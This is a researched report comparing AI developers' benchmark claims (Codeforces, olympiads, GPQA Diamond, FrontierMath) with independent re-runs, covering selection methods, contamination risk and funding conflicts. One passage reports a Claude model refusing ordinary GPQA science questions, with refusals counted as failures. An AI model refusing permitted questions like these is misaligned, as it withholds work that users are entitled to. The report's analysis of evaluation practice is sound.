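DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a Codeforces rating of 2029, at the 96.3rd percentile. They used problems from ten Division 2 contests, with test cases written by experts, and calculated the expected rating and the percentage of competitors. Their one-sentence description of the test omits the number of attempts, any time penalty and who the competitors were.

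OpenAI's February 2025 paper on o3, o1's successor, is much more informative. It gives o3 a rating of 2724, at the 99.8th percentile, and includes a table of results for every problem. The test used 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024, after o3's training data cut-off. OpenAI calls them Division 1 contests, but only four were for Division 1 alone, and the other eight start with much easier problems.

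For each problem, o3 produced 1,162 programs. A learned scoring function ranked them, and OpenAI counted the problem as solved if any of ten submissions passed the full set of tests. This is slightly more generous than the real rules, because human contestants see only the results of preliminary tests during the contest. OpenAI argues that the difference is small, since those tests are usually strong in Division 1 and o3 rarely failed many times before succeeding.

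For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. This was conservative, because a model can work on all the problems at once and its real times would have earned it a higher rating. OpenAI also checked that its method recovered the known ratings of human contestants. The tested model was an early checkpoint, though, so the rating does not necessarily apply to the o3 that OpenAI later sold.

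This is what each developer disclosed in its account of the Codeforces test:

| | o1 (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | o3 (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and percentile | 1673, 89th | 2029, 96.3rd | 2724, 99.8th |
| Contests | Not listed at launch; OpenAI later specified Division 1 contests from December 2023 and 2024 | Ten from Division 2, not named | Twelve, all named |
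| Attempts per problem | 10 | Not stated | 10 |
| Selection among answers | Not stated | Not stated | Ten from 1,162, by a learned scoring function |
| Time | Not stated | Not stated | Median score of comparable humans |
| Population | "Human competitors" | "Competitors" | Active users on the Codeforces leaderboard |

The method for selecting which programs to submit deserves its own row because it can raise a rating more than a new model can. OpenAI reports three ratings for o1-ioi, a version of o1 trained further for programming contests. The model alone reached 1807. Rejecting programs that failed each problem's sample tests raised the rating to 2092. A full selection strategy, which grouped and ranked many candidate programs, raised it to 2214, a gain of 407 points over the model alone without any further training.

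A rating's percentile also depends on the population it is compared with, as it did for the bar exam. OpenAI put GPT-4o's rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, while an outside team's table, discussed below, puts a model rated 804 at the 29th. The two populations must be quite different, and the outside team's probably includes many more weak or occasional competitors. Near the top the gap is only a few percentile points but still large in relative terms. About 4% of OpenAI's population is above 2092, and only 1.5% of the outside team's is above 2116.

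### Outside ratings of the same models

The most detailed outside check was *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), published in June by a group that includes medallists from international programming contests. The group collected 584 problems from Codeforces and other leading contests as the contests ran, before solutions appeared online, to limit contamination. Every model received the same short prompt and had one attempt per problem, with no tools for running code.

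They also calculated ratings differently. Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating *d*, set so that a person with that rating has a 50% chance of solving it. A contestant with a rating of *r* then solves it with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *r*)/400))

The model's rating is the *r* that best fits its successes and failures, after a mild adjustment towards a typical value. It does not depend on speed or place in the standings. The method accounts for how hard the problems are. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high effort setting, solved 75% of the problems on one easy topic and 37% on a harder one, but its rating was 1923 on the easy topic and 2495 on the harder one.

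The resulting ratings were far below the developers' own. The high-effort o4-mini came out at 2116, while OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini. DeepSeek-R1 came out at 1442, compared with DeepSeek's 2029. (The table's percentile column counts from the top, so the 1.5% beside o4-mini means the 98.5th percentile.)

The two o4-mini ratings were not measured under comparable conditions. OpenAI allowed several attempts and gave the model a terminal, where it could compile its programs, try them on the sample inputs and compare them with a slow but reliable solution. To test the effect of more attempts, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues gave the medium-effort o4-mini ten tries per problem, and its rating rose from 1793 to 2334. They attribute most of the remaining gap of about 400 points to tools. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and reasoning effort may explain part of the gap. On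 a single attempt, the model's rating was 323 points higher at high effort than at medium, but the team stopped at three attempts for high effort because the runs cost so much.

OpenAI's table for o3 keeps the model and the problems the same, so it gives a cleaner estimate of how much attempts and selection contribute. Adding up its columns gives these totals for the 102 problems. The ratings are rough estimates from the problem-difficulty formula, without the adjustment.

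| How o3's answers counted | Problems solved | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| One program, chosen at random | 46 | 2100 |
| Ten programs, chosen at random | 62 | 2500 |
| Ten programs, chosen from 1,162 by the scoring function | 73 | 2800 |

The last rating is close to the 2724 that OpenAI calculated from contest places, so the shortcut seems reasonable. Roughly 700 points of o3's rating depend on how many programs OpenAI generated and how it chose among them. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct, and the scoring function ranked one of those 6 first. Finding a correct program this way is a real ability of the whole system, but someone who asks the model once won't see it.

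The choice of problems can also favour or penalise a model. OpenAI left out one contest because it included an interactive problem, in which a program exchanges messages with the judge, and this was inconvenient to grade. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that the rating of high-effort o4-mini fell to about 1500 on interactive problems. Its rating also fell from a peak above 2300 to about 1900 in the most recent contests. They suggest that problem setters may have begun to target the weaknesses of AI models to deter cheating. If so, ratings that developers report from contests in different months are not directly comparable.

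An earlier benchmark, CodeElo, tried to make such ratings comparable by submitting models' programs to Codeforces. This avoids home-made tests, which may accept a wrong program. But Zheng, Dong and colleagues point out that the site limits automated submissions, so others can't easily repeat the evaluation on a large scale. The LiveCodeBench Pro team objects that CodeElo is open to contamination because it uses archived contests whose solutions may be in a model's training data.

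### How far the rating moves with the method

*When Elo Lies* measures how much a model's rating changes when only the procedure changes. Zheng, Dong and colleagues built a local copy of 37 Codeforces contests from 2025 and tested five models on eight of them, two from each division.

They first varied the order of submissions. If a model writes several programs for a problem and one is correct, each wrong program submitted before it adds a penalty. The largest difference in one contest was 394 points, but the typical effect was much smaller. For the model DeepSeek v3.1, it averaged 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine.

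The choice of contests mattered far more. DeepSeek v3.1 had an average rating of 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122 points. Its rating was lower in the easier division because a contest for beginners can't measure how strong a strong player is. Two other models had the same Division 4 rating, 1500.5, which suggests they had hit a ceiling.

Chance also affected the ratings. The researchers ran each model three times on the same eight contests. One model's average rating ranged from 1483 to 1832, while another's stayed within 29 points. In a single Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its ratings for the two runs differed by 1,348 points.

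These extremes are based on one or two contests per division, so they overstate the uncertainty in the developers' ratings, which are based on 10 or 12 contests. The study also relied on test inputs written by language models, so it may have accepted some faulty programs. Still, the study is good evidence that a rating means little unless the developer names the contests.

DeepSeek first reported a Codeforces rating of 2029 for R1, based on Division 2 contests. In May 2025, alongside an updated model, it published a table that gives the same version of R1 a rating of 1530 in a row labelled "Codeforces-Div1". A copy of the table is on a page hosted by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Zheng, Dong and colleagues say that DeepSeek revised the rating, but "revised" is probably the wrong word, because DeepSeek had changed the test.

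It is unclear whether the change of division explains the whole drop. In the LiveCodeBench Pro results, R1 did slightly better in Division 1 (1319) than in Division 2 (1191), and both ratings are well below DeepSeek's. Without the names of the ten original contests and the number of attempts, an outsider can't tell which part of the method produced the other 800 points in Division 2. The May 2025 table at least lists the division, and gives a rating without a percentile.

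### Medals and places in national rankings

Medals seem easier to interpret than ratings, because the contest and the field are known. The conditions still vary a great deal.

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The organisers allowed the entry, and a member of their technical committee hosted the submission portal. The system had the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the students. It scored 213 points, which placed it at the 49th percentile. With its full selection strategy, the same system was at the 98th percentile on Codeforces. IOI contestants are the best young programmers from each country, so a system can be average among them and still rank very high among Codeforces users.

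OpenAI also reported that the system would have scored 362 points, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360, if it had been allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. Contestants are limited to 50, so the result shows only that the system's attempts included good solutions. The later o3 scored 396 within that limit, but OpenAI ran the test itself after the event.

Outsiders can also award hypothetical medals by comparing a model's score with past medal thresholds. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) did this for several models and credited Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with five bronze medals and one silver at past IOIs. In the same month, *LiveCodeBench Pro* reported that no model it tested could solve any of its hardest problems. These findings are compatible because the IOI gives partial credit and a medal doesn't require solving every problem. But past Olympiad problems have been online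 for years, which makes contamination more likely.

OpenAI claimed in its o1 announcement that the model ranked among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the national mathematics Olympiad. The model averaged 11.1 correct answers with one attempt per question and 12.5 with a majority vote over 64 attempts. The top-500 claim is based on a score of 13.9, for which OpenAI generated 1,000 answers to each question and used a learned scoring function to choose one. OpenAI explains this in the body of the post but mentions only the ranking in the opening sentence.

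Google DeepMind and OpenAI each said that a model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for 35 points out of 42. The matching scores make this a good case for comparing organisers' grading with developers' grading. According to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025), these were the first AI systems to reach the gold medal threshold.

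Google DeepMind (2025) had its answers graded by the IMO's own coordinators, using the same criteria as for the students. OpenAI did not enter. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI ran its model on the problems itself and announced its result first, on July 19. Former Olympiad medallists reviewed the model's proofs, according to MWN Lifestyle.

The choice of grader matters more for proofs than for programs, because a computer can run a program against tests, but a person has to decide whether a gap in a proof is harmless or warrants a deduction. Both companies scored 35, exactly the gold threshold in 2025, so losing one point would have reduced either result to silver. OpenAI's graders were former medallists, who are well qualified to judge proofs, and there is no evidence that they were lenient. But they were working for the company's own evaluation,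 whereas Google's score has the same standing as a student's.

An official grade covers only the answers the coordinators receive, not how much computation a company used or how many drafts it discarded. Time limits can also differ. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that an earlier pair of systems had scored 28 points, a silver-medal standard. Software developer Simon Willison recalls on his blog that people first had to translate the problems for those systems, which then took up to three days on some problems. The 2025 model read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit.

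## Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond against outside re-runs

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 science questions with four answer choices each, so scoring it requires no simulated contests or human graders. Anyone who can buy access to a model can repeat the test, and several groups do. Their scores mostly agree with the developers' own, which is good evidence that developers rarely inflate this score by much. This agreement is weaker evidence about other benchmarks, and developers can still draw exaggerated conclusions from a correct score.

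### A cheap test to repeat

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has 448 questions, which experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not give away the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite spending over half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Guessing gives 25%, and GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out.

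The expert checkers' 65% accuracy is for the full GPQA set, but *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, attributes it to the 198 Diamond questions. Diamond leaves out the questions that the checkers got wrong, so their accuracy on it must be far higher, and a model that scores 80% on Diamond has not beaten them by 15 points.

To repeat the test, an outsider needs the public questions, an account with the developer and a short program that sends each question and reads the letter in the reply. Based on the figures in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, GPT-5 uses about 8,200 tokens per question, so one pass through the benchmark costs at most about $16. Epoch AI found that four popular programs for running the test used four different prompts, with default randomness settings from 0 to 1. In Epoch AI's own runs, three older models scored between 13% and 15%, worse than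 guessing, because they often didn't give their answer in the required form.

### Eight models compared

Epoch AI compared its own score with the developer's published score for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, at their default randomness setting, and publishes the full logs.

| Model | Published score (%) | Re-run score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error of re-run (points) |
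|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference between the developer's score and the re-run score by the standard error and checked whether the result exceeded 1.96. None of the results exceeded 1. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare, and it found no evidence that developers had used majority voting to raise their scores.

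Seven of the eight published scores came from the model's developer. Mistral had not reported a GPQA result for its model, so the table uses a score from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed.

### How much inflation the comparison could miss

A published score fails this test only if it is at least 3.9 points above the outside re-run for Grok 4, or 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 6 to 9 points, depending on the model. A developer that added three points to its score would probably have passed.

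The eight differences average about 0.7 points, and six are positive. Without Mistral, the average is 1.1 points, and six of seven are positive. If over- and under-reporting were equally likely, at least six of seven would be positive about 6% of the time, so developers' scores may tend to be slightly high. But the average has a standard error of about one point, so scores are unlikely to be typically inflated by more than about three points.

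The test is also more lenient than necessary. Most of the standard error comes from the chance selection of the benchmark's 198 questions, which doesn't affect the difference between the two scores because OpenAI and Epoch AI gave the same model the same questions. Only variation between repeated attempts at the same question can make the scores differ by chance.

A rough calculation separates the two sources of error. Let *V* be the variance due to differences between questions and *W* the variance between attempts at the same question. With one attempt per question, they add up to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging 16 attempts divides *W* by 16. If GPT-5 had the usual 16 runs, then

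*V* + *W* = 0.845 × 0.155 ≈ 0.131

*V* + *W*/16 = 198 × 0.022² ≈ 0.096

This gives *W* ≈ 0.037. The chance error between attempts is √(0.037/198), or about 1.4 points, for a single run and 0.3 points for an average of 16. If OpenAI ran the test once, its 1.2-point lead over the re-run could easily be chance. If it also averaged 16 runs, the lead is about 2.5 standard errors and probably comes from different settings. Outsiders can't tell which applies without knowing how many runs OpenAI used. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which also distinguishes these two kinds of error, found that controlled comparisons can detect differences several times smaller when researchers average out the variation between attempts.

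Because the table includes only one model per developer, it leaves out a much larger discrepancy that Epoch AI reports elsewhere. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 16 outside runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but couldn't identify them. Vals AI got 59% for the model it lists as the latest Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the forum post *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a user of Google's models reported a gap of three to four points for two Gemini models and asked the company how it had run the test.

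Other re-runs support the developers' scores. Vals AI measured 85.6% for GPT-5 and 69.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, both within half a point of the published scores. Maverick's 2.8-point gap, the largest positive one in the table, may therefore be due more to Epoch AI's setup than to Meta's reporting. For Claude Opus 4.1, Vals AI measured 76.3% with extended reasoning and 70.0% without it. The published 74.9% is between the two, so a fair comparison requires knowing which mode each tester used.

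Like re-runs in general, these can't detect contamination.

### Newer models and other benchmarks

Two directories, There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* and AI Stats, list developers' scores for several later models. The table compares these scores with Vals AI's measurements.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Vals AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 95.5 | −1.2 |
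| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.2 | 90.2 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.6 | 93.2 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8 | 91.7 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 91.7 | +0.7 |

Four of the five developers' scores are higher than the outside re-runs, and the average difference is one point. Three of the models are OpenAI's, so the sample is narrow. Claude Opus 4.7 is the outlier, with a gap of four points, or eight questions. A difference in reasoning effort or prompt could explain that gap, but the scores alone can't show whether it does.

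Refusals can produce a far larger gap. As with Fable 5.1, when Claude Fable 5 refused a question, Vals AI passed it to an older model, in this case Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a combined score of 93.18%, or 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Both scores are accurate, but about two-fifths of the correct answers in the higher one came from Opus 4.8.

GPQA Diamond has unusually many outside re-runs. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers reported on 148 benchmarks. Artificial Analysis independently measures 13 of those benchmarks. Outside results are also rare in developers' own documents. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on openly available models, found third-party evaluations in only eight.

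The broadest survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. For example, GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The lower figure came from LLM Stats, the site that had recorded GPT-4's bar exam percentile as the model's score.

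The survey counts differences between any two organisations, including two outsiders, and its threshold does not account for chance error, so such disagreement does not mean that developers inflated half of their scores. Reuel and colleagues also warn that their software may sometimes treat two different benchmarks as one, which would create false disagreements. Still, the close agreement on GPQA Diamond is probably not typical, because most tests are harder to repeat in the same way.

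### Little room left at the top

By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had called GPQA "clearly saturated". Vals AI has stopped running Diamond on new models for the same reason. Its final ranking, from September 2026, has 26 models above 90%, all within 5.3 points of each other. GPT-6 Astra holds the top two places on Artificial Analysis' list, with 96.3% and 96.1% at different effort settings. Gemini 3.8 Flash is next, one point behind the leader, or about two questions.

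GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are too few to reliably separate models with similar scores. In a worked example with that many questions, Miller calculates that two models would have to differ by 13.2 points for a comparison to detect the gap 80% of the time. With ten answers per question instead of one, the required gap falls to 7.5 points. His example assumes that the questions vary widely in difficulty. Chance errors are smaller when scores are near 100%, but the gaps between models are smaller there too.

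Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions. According to the directory LabIndex, Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the questions, or about 10 to 20, are invalid, which would put the practical ceiling at about 95%. Astra misses only about seven. If the estimate is right, Astra must match the official answer on some of the faulty questions, either by luck, by working out what the question writer intended, or by having seen the answers in training. But the estimate may be too high.

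### From a correct score to a justified claim

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, uses GPQA to show how a sound test can end up supporting an inflated claim. It recommends asking what exactly the developer claims, what it tested and whether the two match. One of its examples is Anthropic's description of Claude as having "graduate-level reasoning capabilities".

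*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a test can measure directly, such as accuracy on a kind of exam question, from abstract qualities such as reasoning. It argues that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured, and applies this principle to three claims about GPQA.

The narrowest claim is that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high GPQA score is direct evidence for this. The remaining doubts are whether the questions cover the three subjects evenly and whether the model would do as well on other multiple-choice science tests.

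A broader claim is that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general. A model can sometimes answer a GPQA question by ruling out the three wrong options, which it can't do outside a test, where questions don't come with options. The claim therefore needs evidence that GPQA scores predict performance on questions without options. Salaudeen and colleagues give the similar example of a claim that a higher GPQA score predicts a higher score on a PhD qualifying exam. Researchers could check this by giving several models both tests.

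The broadest claim is that the model has a general reasoning ability that extends beyond human specialisms. To support it, researchers would have to show that GPQA scores correlate with other measures of reasoning, and that the scores don't mainly reflect something else, such as memorised facts. A GPQA score alone can't show either. Other evidence may still support the claim.

The framework is better for finding a missing step in an argument than for deciding how much evidence is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings of the three claims subjective, and they based them only on evidence in the original GPQA paper. But distinguishing between the claims is still useful, because good results on hard questions don't guarantee good results on easy ones. Epoch AI reported in its May 2026 newsletter that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one question wrong in GSM8K, a set of grade-school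 mathematics problems. It was something of a trick question, and people get it wrong too.

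## OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, is almost entirely secret. This protects it from contamination, but few people can check a score, whereas anyone can re-run GPQA Diamond because its questions are public. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved just over 25% of the FrontierMath problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. A month later, it became public that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had most of the answers. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that customers could buy, and it solved about 10%.

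Most of the gap is probably because OpenAI tested a different version of o3 with more computation. There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained the model on the answers, but outsiders could not rule that out at the time.

### The benchmark and the December claim

Epoch AI published FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. The core set had 300 problems in three tiers. The Chinese technology news site 量子位 compares Tier 1 to hard undergraduate and Olympiad problems, Tier 2 to advanced graduate work and Tier 3 to the exploratory problems of an early doctorate (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says a specialist needs several hours for a typical problem and several days for the hardest.

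A model answers each FrontierMath problem with a short Python function that returns a definite mathematical object, often a whole number, so a program can grade it. Because nobody grades the reasoning, a model can get credit for a numerical shortcut or for an answer that rests on an unproved assumption.

When OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on December 20, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that every available model scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 had scored over 25% internally "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. Chen thus disclosed the most important condition, but he didn't say how much computation he meant. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matches what Epoch AI later measured.

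### Who paid, and who could see the answers

On the day of the o3 presentation, Epoch AI added a line to the fifth version of its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The first four versions hadn't mentioned the company. In January, a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained about this in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI had made contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss problems by email, so many assumed that nobody else would see their work. Some apparently would have declined to take part if they had known that OpenAI had access.

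Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funder, or the funder's access to the data, until around o3's launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, without naming the lab. It added in a fuller statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that it had always been free to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. The contract therefore doesn't explain why many of them didn't know that an AI company was involved.

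According to the statement, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems. Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems.

The held-out set was still unfinished when OpenAI announced its score, so nobody could have tested o3 on the completed version. Besiroglu's reply described the set as already allowing independent checks, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that the group was still developing it and had not verified the 25%.

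Epoch AI later kept back more. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, 50 research-level problems that professors and postdocs had mostly devised from their own work. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact division for the problems that were not public samples:

| | Private problems | Problems OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
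| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

### What OpenAI could have done with its access

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Several commenters told him to get that in writing. A contributing mathematician replied that a written promise would not reassure him much either, because it would be hard to check whether OpenAI had kept it.

Other commenters noted that a company with the answers can score each experimental model on the problems and keep whichever training choices help, a use the promise doesn't obviously cover. This can raise the final score even if no problem enters the training data. OpenAI's competitors could only send a finished model to Epoch AI and get one number back, which is much less useful for this purpose.

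*'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported on January 21 that OpenAI had not yet said whether it had used its access in training o3. An OpenAI researcher gave the company's explanation in a post on X, which the mathematicians' forum in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) links to. He wrote that OpenAI had neither trained on FrontierMath nor used it to guide o3's development. Glazer thought the score was legitimate and saw no reason for OpenAI to lie about internal results, but he stressed that this was his personal opinion and that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had done its own test.

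OpenAI had a conflict of interest because it owned the test, had most of the answers, ran the model and announced the result. That doesn't make the result false, but it removes the usual reason for trusting a secret benchmark, which is that the developer hasn't seen it. The funding itself can reasonably be defended, since good problems are expensive (a commenter's rough estimate was $400,000 to $2 million for the set) and Epoch AI had approached several possible funders, but the secrecy around it is harder to defend.

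### The test of the released model

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath results on April 18. The model solved about 10% of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* lists two other OpenAI models ahead of it, with the smaller o4-mini first, at 15% to 19%, and the older o3-mini second.

Epoch AI lets a model reason at length and run Python code before it submits an answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a limit of a million tokens per problem. Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens. The limit in April was therefore apparently 100,000.

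The 15-point gap is about four times the combined standard error of the two scores, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. A score of 25% on the 180 problems that OpenAI appears to have used has a standard error of 3.2 points, and a score of 10% on 290 problems has a standard error of 1.8 points.

### Why the scores differ

The best-documented explanation is that the released o3 is a different model from the December version. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested the December version on its own puzzles, and its *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI confirmed the models are different. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said in an April livestream that the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use, and that benchmark results might therefore differ. Neither source shows how much worse the change made o3 at mathematics.

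**More computation.** Chen's remark in December documents the preview's extra computation, and OpenAI also told ARC Prize that the released model does not offer that level of computation. The amount, the harness and the number of attempts are undocumented. They could greatly affect the score, as they did for o3's Codeforces rating.

A similar gap for o3-mini suggests that choosing among many attempts doesn't fully explain the discrepancy for o3. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's claim that o3-mini, at high effort and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt. Epoch AI got 11%. If OpenAI's figure is for first attempts, the difference must come from something else, such as the harness, token limit or model version.

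Epoch AI says that OpenAI's result may be for an earlier set of 180 problems, compared with 290 in its own test. Nobody has published o3's results on both sets. If the 180 problems are nearly all among the 290, the choice of set can explain only part of the gap. Even if all 29 of the released model's correct answers were in the smaller set, it would have scored about 16% on that set, nine points below OpenAI's figure. Some of those answers were surely outside the smaller set, which would make the score lower still.

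Critics also worried that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. The April result is some evidence against this, at least for the released model, because a model that had memorised the solutions to 237 problems would not have missed about 90% of the set. It is weaker evidence about the December version, which outsiders could not test on FrontierMath.

Within days of o3's release, Epoch AI published a score for the model far below the one reported by OpenAI, its sponsor, so the funding evidently didn't stop it from reporting bad news.

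### What the held-out problems show

The held-out problems give a more direct test for later models, because a model trained on the solutions its developer had should do better on those problems than on the rest. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

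The Tier 4 result is reassuring, since contamination would produce a difference in the opposite direction. The result for Tiers 1–3 is less informative than it looks, because with only 53 held-out problems, a difference would have to be about 15 points to be significant, and moderate contamination could go unnoticed. OpenAI also had the text of those 53 problems and could in principle have worked out the answers itself. The held-out problems in Tier 4 don't have this weakness, but there are only 20 of them.

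### Disclosure since 2025

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. Its benchmark pages now carry a funding notice. When xAI paid for a test of its model Grok 4 on Tier 4, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement. It published a score of 2% and noted that 8 of the 48 attempts had connection errors.

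Epoch AI has also changed its access rules. Its newer collection, Open Problems, contains questions that mathematicians haven't answered. Epoch charges for the programs that check solutions, but commits on the collection's *FrontierMath* page to offering them to everyone on the same terms. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original benchmark.

### Errors and a second version

Keeping the problems secret also meant that few people could check them for mistakes. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. 量子位 reports that the review began after OpenAI, which had access to the problems as the benchmark's sponsor, found more errors than expected in its own testing. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 then searched for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked them one by one.

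Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath on June 12, 2026, after correcting 135 problems and removing 12, together 42% of the original 350. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. A correct solution will usually be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so the 25% and 10% scores probably both understated what o3 could solve. This does little to explain the gap between them.

### Who runs the tests now

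Epoch AI has produced many of the better-known scores itself, but its methods have varied. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that Epoch AI entered the problems for GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because of technical trouble. The model solved 15 of 48 problems on Tier 4. The paper *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a blind test of a Google research system, in which Epoch AI's staff typed in the problems and Google's developers never saw them. That system solved 23 of 48, but it had no limit on tokens or model calls, so its score isn't directly comparable with those from Epoch AI's standard setup.

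OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4 of FrontierMath version 2, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, OpenAI changed the score it listed for Fable 5.1 more than once around the launch. Version 2 has 41 private Tier 4 problems, so 97.6% is 40 out of 41, and Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is four problems, or about 1.7 standard errors.

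OpenAI's post doesn't make clear who ran this test, though its general note on where it tests its models suggests that OpenAI did. But under the last terms that Epoch AI described, OpenAI did not have access to 20 of the original 48 problems, and at least 13 of those must still be among the 41. So either Epoch AI ran at least part of the test or OpenAI has since gained access to more of the problems.

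Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 have risen sharply, regardless of who ran the tests. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. By September 12, 2026, AI models had between them solved every problem at least once, and Epoch AI called the tier saturated. Astra solved the last remaining problem. The mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

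Epoch AI has since turned to problems whose answers no sponsor can have in advance. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, using a published harness and a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, and the four other systems they tested solved none.

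## Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard

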